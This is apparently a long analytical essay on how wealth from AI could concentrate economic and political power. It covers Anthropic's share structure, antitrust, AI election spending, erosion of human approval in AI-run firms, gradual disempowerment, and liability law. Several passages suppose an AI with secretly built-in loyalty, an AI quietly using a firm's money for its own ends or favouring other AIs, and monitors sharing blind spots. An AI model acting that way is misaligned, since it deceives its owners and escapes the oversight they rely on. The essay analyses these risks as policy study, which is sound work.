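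Small companies can also borrow or sell shares to pay for a good idea. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised $107.3 billion in November 2026 from the public and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. This suggests newcomers don't need a fortune of their own, but it also fits the prediction that investors will hand huge sums to a few decision-makers.

As a remedy, Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining by people who produce information, such as journalists, researchers and artists. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has a licensing deal with OpenAI, but an AI company can easily do without one local newspaper. A thousand newspapers that withheld their articles together would have more influence. Through an organization they trusted, they could demand payment, reports on how AI companies use their work, or limits on some uses. Ordinary users could do the same with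 records of their conversations with AI.

Such groups would need legal protection, because competitors who agree on prices can break antitrust law. They would also need ways to stop AI companies from taking their work without permission, and to estimate how much that work improves a model. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, since AI companies have political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate. They also don't think open models would solve the problem if those models lagged behind the best ones or if only people with capital could profit from them.

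The groups' bargaining power would depend on whether AI companies still need new information from people. AI now produces original research, so researchers may have less to withhold in a few years. High licensing fees could also protect the largest AI companies by keeping out newcomers that can't afford to pay. Collective bargaining might therefore spread some income more widely without increasing the number of AI companies.

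### When control is narrower than ownership

An AI company can have millions of shareholders while a few people control it. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it described two special shares. One carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and belongs to a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders run. Each founder has an equal say in how to cast those votes, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The other share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is supposed to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

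Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly an eighth of the company, but if they all agree, they cast about 61% of the votes on general matters, including those from their ordinary shares. After the offering, each still had about 240 million ordinary shares, by Financial Express' figures, worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2.5% of the company, but they could keep the votes attached to a special share, Fortune reported in October 2026. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Anthropic gives its strategic partners only minimal voting rights.

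Elon Musk has a larger stake in his company SpaceX and even firmer control of it. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that he has a right to about 42% of its profits and controls more than 80% of its votes.

Anthropic's founders answer to more people than Musk does. Boards usually appoint and dismiss chief executives, so the trust's directors could in principle replace Dario Amodei. The founders' majority will also end if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days, according to Fortune. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then split into three groups that serve three-year terms. This would slow any attempt by other shareholders to take over.

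Anthropic argues that this arrangement lets it put its mission ahead of profit, and it warns investors that its decisions may hurt their returns. Ordinary shareholders might well have pushed for faster growth, so giving them more votes would not necessarily make the company safer. But if the founders and trustees made a serious mistake, shareholders could not vote to correct it. Spreading the income from AI through pension funds would therefore do little to spread control.

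### Competition policy

Governments can try to keep rents small by blocking mergers. The US Department of Justice has asked how Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would affect competition, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials want to know whether the deal would let Nvidia control a main route by which models reach developers. Nvidia says Hugging Face would keep working with other chip and cloud companies. The inquiry is part of an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, and it may not lead to any action.

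Companies can also weaken competition without a merger. In 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip startup Groq and hired its engineers. The Justice Department has also examined that agreement. Google competes with Anthropic but owns a stake in it, so Google profits when Anthropic succeeds and has less reason to compete for every customer. Merger rules also can't stop a company from growing by winning customers.

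Companies that sell computing power can also use its scarcity to gain an advantage. Justice Department investigators have looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. A rule against this would let customers buy chips from one company and networking equipment from another. A broader rule could require chipmakers and cloud providers to treat all customers equally. This would help startups that now wait behind larger buyers, but it would not increase the supply of chips, so someone would still have to decide which customers would go without.

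Governments could also require AI companies to sell their best models to competitors. The LessWrong essay quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic restricts competitors' use of its tools because it thinks it is ahead of them. This requirement would let rivals build on the leading model and make distillation easier. But companies might invest less if they had to share the results. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2004 Supreme Court case about Verizon's telephone network in which Justice Antonin Scalia made this objection. Companies would also still need the right to refuse customers who might use a model to cause harm.

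Breaking up an AI company would be easier in one way than breaking up a factory, because both halves could keep a full copy of the model and would compete on price from the first day. But each would have to train its own next model, which would raise the total cost of training. The old company's shareholders would own both halves, and their wealth would fall only as far as competition reduced the rent. If the same founders controlled both halves, though, there might be little competition. Separating a chipmaker from its cloud or software business would avoid the extra training costs but would not reduce its share of the chip market.

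More competition could also make AI more dangerous. A company that delays a model for three months of safety tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, whereas a monopolist can wait. Vincent and colleagues argue, however, that a company would have to set safety aside to become dominant, so the most reckless competitor would be the most likely to win.

Both dangers are plausible, and the size of the prize may matter more than the number of rivals. If second place is also profitable, a company loses less by waiting than it would in a winner-take-all contest. Access rules and other policies that reduce the leader's rent could therefore make rivals less eager to rush.

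Safety rules that bind every company would help more directly, but they can also reduce competition. A $50 million test costs a company with $1 billion in sales 5% of its revenue, but a company with $50 billion in sales only 0.1%. A government could avoid this by paying for the tests itself or by exempting smaller companies whose models are too weak to be dangerous.

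## How wealth from AI could become political power

Merger controls, safety rules and taxes depend on a government willing to enforce them against very rich companies. Wealth from AI could weaken that willingness in four ways. Workers could lose the power to strike, most tax revenue could come from a few AI companies, owners could buy influence, and leaders could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse their orders.

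### Workers who can no longer strike

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in 19th-century Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave the vote to people who would use it to raise the elites' taxes because they feared revolution. A promise to share their wealth would not have calmed the poor, because the elites could break it once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise believable, since poor voters could then set the taxes themselves.

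Suppose the average income in a country is 100, but the poorest 80% of people earn only 50 each. The government can tax everyone's income at up to 40% and share the proceeds equally, but at higher rates people would hide their income. With the full 40% tax, each poor person ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy half of the economy, and the poor would divide the rest among themselves, getting 62.5 each. They would therefore revolt if they were left with 50, but not if they had the vote and could use it to impose the full tax.

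The elite might try to pay the 70 only in years when a revolution is possible. Starting from such a year, the average value of this offer to a poor person is

*y* + *t*(*Y* − *y*)(1 − β(1 − *q*))

Here *y* is a poor person's income, *Y* is the average income, *t* is the tax rate and *q* is the chance that a revolution is possible in any given year. β, set here to 0.95, is the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. The offer is worth 52 if a revolution is possible in one year out of twenty, so the poor reject it. It is worth 68 if a revolution is possible in nine years out of ten, and they accept it without getting the vote. Elites therefore give up power when the threat is serious but rare. Acemoglu and Robinson think the second case may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

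AI could affect this calculation in opposite ways. If most people lost their wages and had only 10 each, they would gain from a revolution even if it destroyed 85% of the economy. But if AI-run police could defeat any revolution, the elite would not have to offer anything.

Trammell and Patel discuss a 2021 argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that people will lose their political power once AI takes away their economic power. Democracy was rare for thousands of years and spread only when economies came to need large numbers of workers who could organize. On this view, democracy may not last once economies no longer need those workers.

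Some historical evidence supports the argument. *Workers of the World, Unite!* tests Acemoglu and Robinson's theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighboring countries to measure the threat each government faced. It finds strong support for the theory, and some evidence that wars also led to wider voting rights. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) compares protest movements from 1900 to 2006. Those dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any others. Workers could organize through unions, social democratic parties and labor networks abroad. *Who Revolts?* (2019), the academic version of the study, finds mixed evidence for middle-class movements. This is discouraging if office workers are to defend democracy after factory workers have lost their leverage.

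Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of an armed population was the main cause of democracy, because countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. This evidence doesn't count against the power of strikes, since strikers don't need guns. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class contributed to democracy, especially to votes for women.

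A bigger gap in the argument is that keeping democracy may require different things from winning it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that an elite can never take the vote back, so it doesn't cover what would happen if workers later lost their leverage. They justify this assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes difficult once they have voting rights and political parties. If that is right, democracy could last for some time after the conditions that produced it have gone.

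### Governments that live on AI taxes

Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens. A state that pays for good schools gets better-paid workers, who then pay more tax. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided most of the revenue. A government might still value its people, but spending on them would no longer pay for itself.

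Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on all companies provided an average of 11.5% in 2022. Drago and Laine would see a large shift away from the OECD pattern as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

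Resource wealth does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services and cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

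Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute Oman's generosity to credible threats of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the spread of the vote in a similar way. Drago and Laine don't expect such threats to protect people from governments with advanced AI. These governments could use surveillance to detect a revolt early and drones to suppress it, and a ruler who no longer felt threatened could stop paying.

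Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has remained a democracy. It invests its oil income in a national fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, also cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

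This is good news for today's established democracies, which would have their institutions in place before AI became the main source of revenue. However, Norway is a limited test because about 70% of its revenue comes from other sources. Its government has always needed working taxpayers, while the government of a fully automated country could do without them.

An oil field can't leave the country, and its government can seize it, but an AI company can build its next data center abroad or withdraw its services. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which the largest AI companies use this power to launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country. The power to withhold something essential would then have passed from workers to owners. If five companies each paid 15% of a country's taxes, one of them could credibly threaten to leave, whereas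 ten million workers who together paid as much as that company could hardly all leave at once.

Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. It depends on the companies having no equal rivals, because otherwise a government could switch suppliers.

The ability to move wealth could also make owners less hostile to democracy. Von Knebel reviews research suggesting that elites accept democracy more readily when they can escape high taxes by moving their capital. Oil deposits can't be moved, which may be one reason why many oil states are still authoritarian. AI owners might therefore be more willing than oil rulers to tolerate elections, but they would be harder to tax.

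### Campaigns, lobbying and media

The AI industry made its first large attempt to influence American elections in the 2026 midterms. Two groups led the spending, and they wanted opposite things. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors light national regulation. Public First favors stricter rules, and Anthropic has provided half of the $80 million raised by its political action committee, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these results for Congress:

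| Group | Spending | Backed candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The two groups spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where parties choose their candidates, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) takes these figures from an analysis by The Intercept, which reported that the groups held back once they saw how voters felt about AI and data centers.

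Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the side that spent less won. In South Carolina, the anti-regulation network spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

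Individual donors spent much more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections. About $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won almost every statewide race there, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, who did badly nationwide.

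By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. This probably limited what the industry's money could achieve. But HR NEWS notes that few voters rank AI among the issues that decide their vote, so the Democrats' victory was not mainly a verdict on AI. Money may have more influence on questions that voters aren't following. Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy that might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A voter could therefore help elect a candidate the group backed without knowing what its donors wanted.

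Political spending doesn't guarantee donors the policies they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Lobbyists who only want to stop a law don't need to win many elections. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so an industry that persuades 41 senators can block almost any regulation. New taxes on AI owners would face similar resistance.

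The midterms also can't show what much richer owners could do. Public First's total spending equals about 0.3% of the $20 billion in shares that each Anthropic founder held after the company went public. An owner with that much could spend a hundred times what Public First did and still be very rich. Each extra advertisement would probably persuade fewer people than the last, but a large fortune could also pay for newspapers, research institutes and well-paid jobs for former officials.

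AI companies could also gain influence through their chatbots, which many people ask for information and advice. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. An owner could try to use this ability to change people's political views. Doing so secretly for years would be much harder than persuading people in an experiment. Rival companies, journalists and employees would all have reasons to expose it.

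### Orders that fewer people could refuse

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay a decision or tell a journalist about it. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1% chance of refusing an illegal order, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If ten operators of armed drones replace those soldiers, and each has the same chance of refusing, there is about a 90% chance that all ten will obey. Real soldiers influence one another, so one refusal might start a mutiny or have no effect, but a smaller group is still easier to select for loyalty.

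Von Knebel finds that leaders' need for soldiers helped spread democracy. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments wanted many people to fight and pay higher taxes. An army of machines would give leaders less reason to make such concessions. A model in *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) suggests that the more a government automates, the more it would gain from repression, and vice versa.

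Human soldiers don't always prevent coups, and 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but AI could make them easier in three ways: a government could train military AI to obey its leader rather than the law, a developer could give the AI a secret loyalty, or someone could hack it. A rich owner can't simply buy an army, but an AI company that supplied one could build a secret loyalty into it.

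Employees can also restrain a company's leaders. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees strongly protested over the Bores race. Employees have this leverage because the company needs their work, and they would have little if AI did that work instead.

In principle, AI could refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, because it would not fear punishment or go along with its comrades. But someone would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and anyone who could secretly retrain it could remove the restriction. Independent checks on military AI would therefore have to cover its training as well as its use.

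### Can voters still tax the owners?

As long as elections work, a majority can vote to tax the rich, even if their own work is worth little. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to increase social tensions in advanced democracies but thinks economic growth and governments' ability to respond may offset the damage. The midterms support this view, since some of the world's richest people spent hundreds of millions of dollars and many of their candidates lost.

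This reply assumes that elections stay fair and that officials enforce the laws that follow. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study that found that only a fifth of democracies avoid a breakdown once such a decline begins. 80,000 Hours adds that an economy transformed by AI could change so quickly between elections that voters would have little influence over it.

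Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should also do less economic harm once the economy no longer depends on hard work. They add that people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so voters might accept much higher taxes on it without wanting the state to interfere with other rights.

Owners may resist a tax just as strongly even if it costs society less. If capital earns 30% of national income, a 50% tax on capital income takes 15% of national income from its owners. If capital earns 95%, the same tax takes 47.5%, so they have about three times as much reason to fight it. Trammell and Patel show that a democracy could afford to share the wealth, but they explicitly say this holds only while democracy lasts.

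### Keeping the power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel also argue that people can have power without being useful. Someone who can do enough damage may have to be taken seriously even if nobody needs their work. AI could spread this ability widely, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel want people to keep enough power to demand a say in laws and in how society uses its resources, without everyone being able to destroy the world.

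Trammell and Patel compare political power to physical fitness. People once got exercise through their work, and when machines took over the heavy labor, many started going to the gym. Similarly, a society could deliberately maintain the political power that people used to get from their jobs. They consider this more realistic than trying to keep human labor essential forever, which they think is hopeless.

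Trammell and Patel don't say exactly how it would work. One peaceful possibility is to let citizens withhold things that AI companies need, such as land, electricity and permits. In November 2026, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centers, according to NDTV Profit. If such votes remained binding, residents could stop a project even if it didn't need any of them as workers. But a national government could overrule the cities, and a company could build elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect that data centers might one day operate in international waters or in space.

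Violent disruption would not depend on permits or courts, but it would be far more dangerous. A group that could threaten a data center to demand a fair tax could also threaten a hospital. Governments would have good reasons to suppress that ability, and they could use the surveillance this required to suppress peaceful opposition too. A peaceful system depends on institutions that respect people's right to say no, so it would have to be in place before owners or the government became strong enough to ignore that right.

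### When inequality becomes rule by a few

Great inequality does not always lead to rule by a few. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales was 0.627 in 1871, almost as high as South Africa's modern record. Britain extended the vote again in 1884, and by 1901 the coefficient had fallen to 0.443. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The British elite was very rich, but it still depended on other people and had reason to fear them.

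Rich people also compete with one another. Leading the Future and Public First both got much of their money from the AI industry and used it to oppose each other. A small group could rule only if its members agreed on what they wanted, or if one of them became stronger than all the rest.

The group would also have to get its way on matters that most voters cared about, which AI donors often failed to do in 2026. It would need workers, soldiers and officials to be dispensable, or at least too weak to resist. To stay in power, it would have to stop opponents from using elections, courts or equally good AI against it. These conditions could develop together, since a group that controlled the army could more easily ignore a court. But a wide gap between rich and poor does not by itself create any of them.

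The timing of workers' demands could therefore matter a great deal. While companies and governments still need human labor, workers can strike for rules on military AI, fair elections and a share of the income. If they wait until full automation, they may have to ask for the same things without the leverage of a strike.

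## Whether owners keep control of firms that AI runs

People who own AI-run firms gain power from them only if the firms do what the owners want. Owners usually have the legal right to replace a bad manager, but someone first has to notice that the manager is bad. Shareholders in large companies already rely on accounts that managers prepare, and they count on auditors, journalists and unhappy employees to expose false ones. A firm run entirely by AI would have no employees to complain, and its auditor might also be an AI.

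### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose Maria owns a company that sells truck parts to repair garages. At first an AI system suggests what to stock and what to charge, and her purchasing manager decides. The suggestions are good, so Maria lets the AI place orders and quote prices itself, provided the manager approves each one. He gets 50 requests a day and can spend almost ten minutes on each.

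The business grows until he gets 2,000 requests a day, which leaves him 14 seconds for each. He has rarely found a mistake, and several times when he overruled the AI, it turned out to be right. He starts approving whole pages of requests at once. He still approves every decision, but he would now catch only the most obvious errors.

Then a rival drops approval altogether. Its AI answers garages within a second at any hour, while Maria's customers wait until the manager is at his desk, so a garage with a broken truck buys from the rival. Maria stops requiring approval for orders under $5,000, and a year later for all orders.

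She still owns every share, and she can sell the company, close it or replace the AI. But the AI writes the reports she would use to judge it, and no person knows why the company pays one supplier more than another. If the AI began to favor suppliers whose own AI systems were easy to deal with, she might see only good profits, and she could keep collecting her income long after losing most of her control.

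Owners could lose control without any AI seeking power or suddenly taking over. AI would have to improve first, because the AIs that manage shops today still make too many mistakes for anyone to stop checking them. Supervision may not improve as fast as the models do. Nat Purser, who works on AI audits at a research institute, says in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

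Maria dropped the approval step because her rival was free to skip it. Regulators require pilots on every passenger flight, so airlines do not compete by flying without them. A similar rule for parts dealers would protect the manager's job but would not make his 14-second checks more useful.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry from firms to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, voluntary steps. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But the systems also serve people because they cannot run without human participation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived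 without it.

A customer can buy coffee because thousands of farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because her own work is useful to someone else. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach workers, so firms would have less reason to make what workers want. More and more production might serve other AI-run firms.

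Companies that insist on close human oversight would fall behind. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such obligations for AI. And people who expect AI to take a job stop training for it, so fewer will be able to check the AI's work later.

Culture depends on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out when their community failed. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful ideology alive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and unrelated models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines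 could easily reproduce it.

Governments need people to write and interpret laws, as well as to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. If AI drafted statutes, advised legislators and helped decide cases, the law could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI. Citizens could still vote, but elected politicians might not understand the laws they passed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between the state and the economy as easily as help, so a healthy state may not correct an unhealthy economy. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence laws and attitudes toward smoking. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. If officials instead protected culture by controlling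 what AI could publish, they would gain power over what voters believe.

People might live better than they do today while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In a worse outcome, AI-run firms would outbid people for land and energy until they could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

They do not estimate how likely any of this is, and their argument assumes that systems that need people less will serve them worse, which does not necessarily follow. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Deliberate influence can therefore achieve a lot by itself. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials run the pension system. A fully automated society might have no such workers or officials.

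Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. These figures would show how common companies like Maria's have become. They also propose limits on AI autonomy, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries that evaded them would gain an advantage. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

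### The comparison with aristocrats

Beren draws a similar conclusion from the Industrial Revolution in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Landowners held most capital and controlled politics, so they were well placed to buy the new factories and railways, but industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries.

Beren argues that most of the growth happened in new firms, so landowners who invested only in established businesses missed it. Landowners also knew how much a farmer could make from a field and could charge nearly all of it as rent, but they could not tell how much a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Human investors may understand AI-run firms as poorly as landowners understood factories.

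Beren argues that owners will be diluted to almost nothing if even 1% of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth. This is true, but at that rate it takes 69 rounds for owners to lose half of their share. If half of the value goes to newcomers, which is closer to his estimate for the past, owners have about 3% of their original share left after five rounds.

Taxes can move wealth from AI systems back to people. If 1% of people's wealth passes to AI systems in each round, and taxes return 10% of the AI systems' wealth, people's share settles at about 91%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who controls the government, and Beren expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power.

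The law also let the industrialists own their factories, an advantage that AI systems lack. When an AI makes a firm richer today, the gain belongs to the shareholders. Wealth would pass to AI systems only if governments gave them property rights, or if the systems used a firm's money for their own purposes while people still legally owned it. Beren worries about the second possibility because managers already know far more than investors about what happens inside a company.

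Not all aristocrats did badly. The Grosvenor family, who own much of London's Mayfair, are still among the richest in Britain. Many French and Russian nobles did lose their land, but to revolutions rather than to better businessmen. This history shows that a dominant class of owners can lose its position, but it is a poor guide to how, or how fast, human owners might lose theirs.

### What could keep owners in control

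Owners could use AI to monitor AI. A second system could read all 2,000 of Maria's daily orders and pick out the ten that most deserve attention, which would give her manager 48 minutes for each. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems.

This works only if the monitor reliably serves Maria. Otherwise she has two systems she cannot check. A monitor built on the same model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots, as Anthropic's AI chief executive did. She would be safer with a monitor from another company and a person who checked some orders at random, including ones the monitor had approved.

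Another hope is that firms that obey their owners will attract more capital, but this will happen only if investors can measure obedience. Suppose a carefully supervised firm returns 9% a year, while an unsupervised one returns 12% but carries a 5% chance each year that its owners lose everything. The unsupervised firm's average return is then only 6.4%, so investors should prefer the supervised one. If they wrongly believed the risk was 1%, they would expect 10.9% from the unsupervised firm and choose it instead.

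Developers must also know how to build AI that reliably serves its owner. If they do, the comparison with aristocrats is much weaker. A landowner who did not understand factories had to trust an industrialist who had ambitions of his own. Maria could rent an AI manager that was as capable as any industrialist and would pursue only her goals.

Courts and registries depend less on the firm's AI being trustworthy. If a judge orders a bank to freeze a firm's account and the bank obeys, the order works without the AI's cooperation. A public registry could list who owns each AI-run firm and who can shut it down. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) describes a bill that could help, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to set standards for tracking, verifying and controlling AI agents that work without supervision. But if banks and courts also came to rely on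 AI that nobody could check, this protection would depend on trustworthy AI as much as the others do.

### Companies without people in charge

Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but other types of company have looser rules. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that existing law lets an algorithm direct a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC can write most of its rules themselves, so they could agree that the company will do whatever a program decides. In Bayern's scheme, the founder can then leave, and the company continues without human members.

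Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, warned in 2018 that algorithms could use such companies to escape effective regulation. A company with no people behind it would have no owner to imprison. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that LoPucki wants reforms to stop algorithms from setting up companies without adequate human oversight.

No AI system has legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies own property, sign contracts and sue. In Bayern's scheme, the LLC is the legal person and the algorithm controls it. That control may be enough for many practical purposes, if courts accept his reading of the law.

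*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new type of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI would run without continuous supervision. An AI agent may consist of many copies and subagents, so someone it harms may struggle to identify which AI was responsible or who owned it. If the agent had to act through an A-corp, the victim could trace its actions to particular human owners. This would help victims more than owners, who could be held responsible for a firm they did not understand.

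### Whether AI should own property

Mowshowitz discusses Guive Assadi's suggestion that owning property would give AI systems a stake in the legal system. An AI with savings would have a reason to uphold the laws that protect everyone's savings. Property rights could also make it easier for AI systems to trade. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* describes a more limited proposal by Novelli (2023) to grant AI a restricted form of personhood, whether or not the AI is conscious, to help divide liability among the many parties behind a complex system.

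Mowshowitz objects that if AI systems earned the highest returns and could keep them, they would end up with all the capital. They might then work together to take people's property while respecting one another's. Rich groups without political power have often had their property taken.

Personhood could also help people avoid responsibility. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing. Machines also don't need personhood to trade, since laws such as America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already recognize transactions that they carry out.

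For now, the case against AI property is stronger. A stake in the legal system would restrain only an AI that cared about keeping its property, and owning property would give an AI the independent wealth that Beren fears. The idea also has little official support. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending personhood. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed such a law.

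But denying AI systems property rights would not stop them from controlling property. An AI that runs Maria's company can spend the company's money without owning any of it.

### Who answers for an AI-run firm

Lawmakers could require a named person to answer for what an AI does. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, wants executives of AI companies to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their companies are safe and follow the rules. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She has published a framework but has not introduced a bill.

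American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports in a similar way since 2002. Auditors can compare those reports with bank records, but an executive who certifies an AI's safety may have little evidence except tests that AI helped to run. The threat of prison would still give her a good reason to demand systems she could understand.

Liability can also make oversight worth its cost. Suppose Maria's company saves $2 million a year by dropping approvals, but this adds a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its expected cost would rise by $5 million a year, so it would keep the approvals. But if it had only $50 million to lose, the increase would be just $500,000 a year, and it would drop them. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge more or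 insist on better supervision.

Proposals differ over who should be liable. A Republican bill from 2025, described in The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, would keep doctors, lawyers and other professionals liable for errors they make with AI, and protect developers who disclose how their systems work. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead make developers of the most advanced AI liable for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful, and exempt the businesses that use their systems from this new liability.

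Maria would have less reason to supervise her AI if only developers paid, and developers would have less reason to make AI that she could supervise if only she paid. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in Congress, fits the problem better because it has separate rules for developers and for the businesses that deploy their products.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the strongest of the three main bills on advanced AI. The liability clause would help a garage owner whose computers Maria's AI had hacked, but probably not Maria if the AI had wasted her company's money, because she is the developer's customer rather than a third party.

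The draft would also let a federal agency require AI developers to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could stop them from fully automating their own research. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, so Maria and her rival could still let AI run their firms without approval. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

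## How slow concentration differs from a rapid AI takeover

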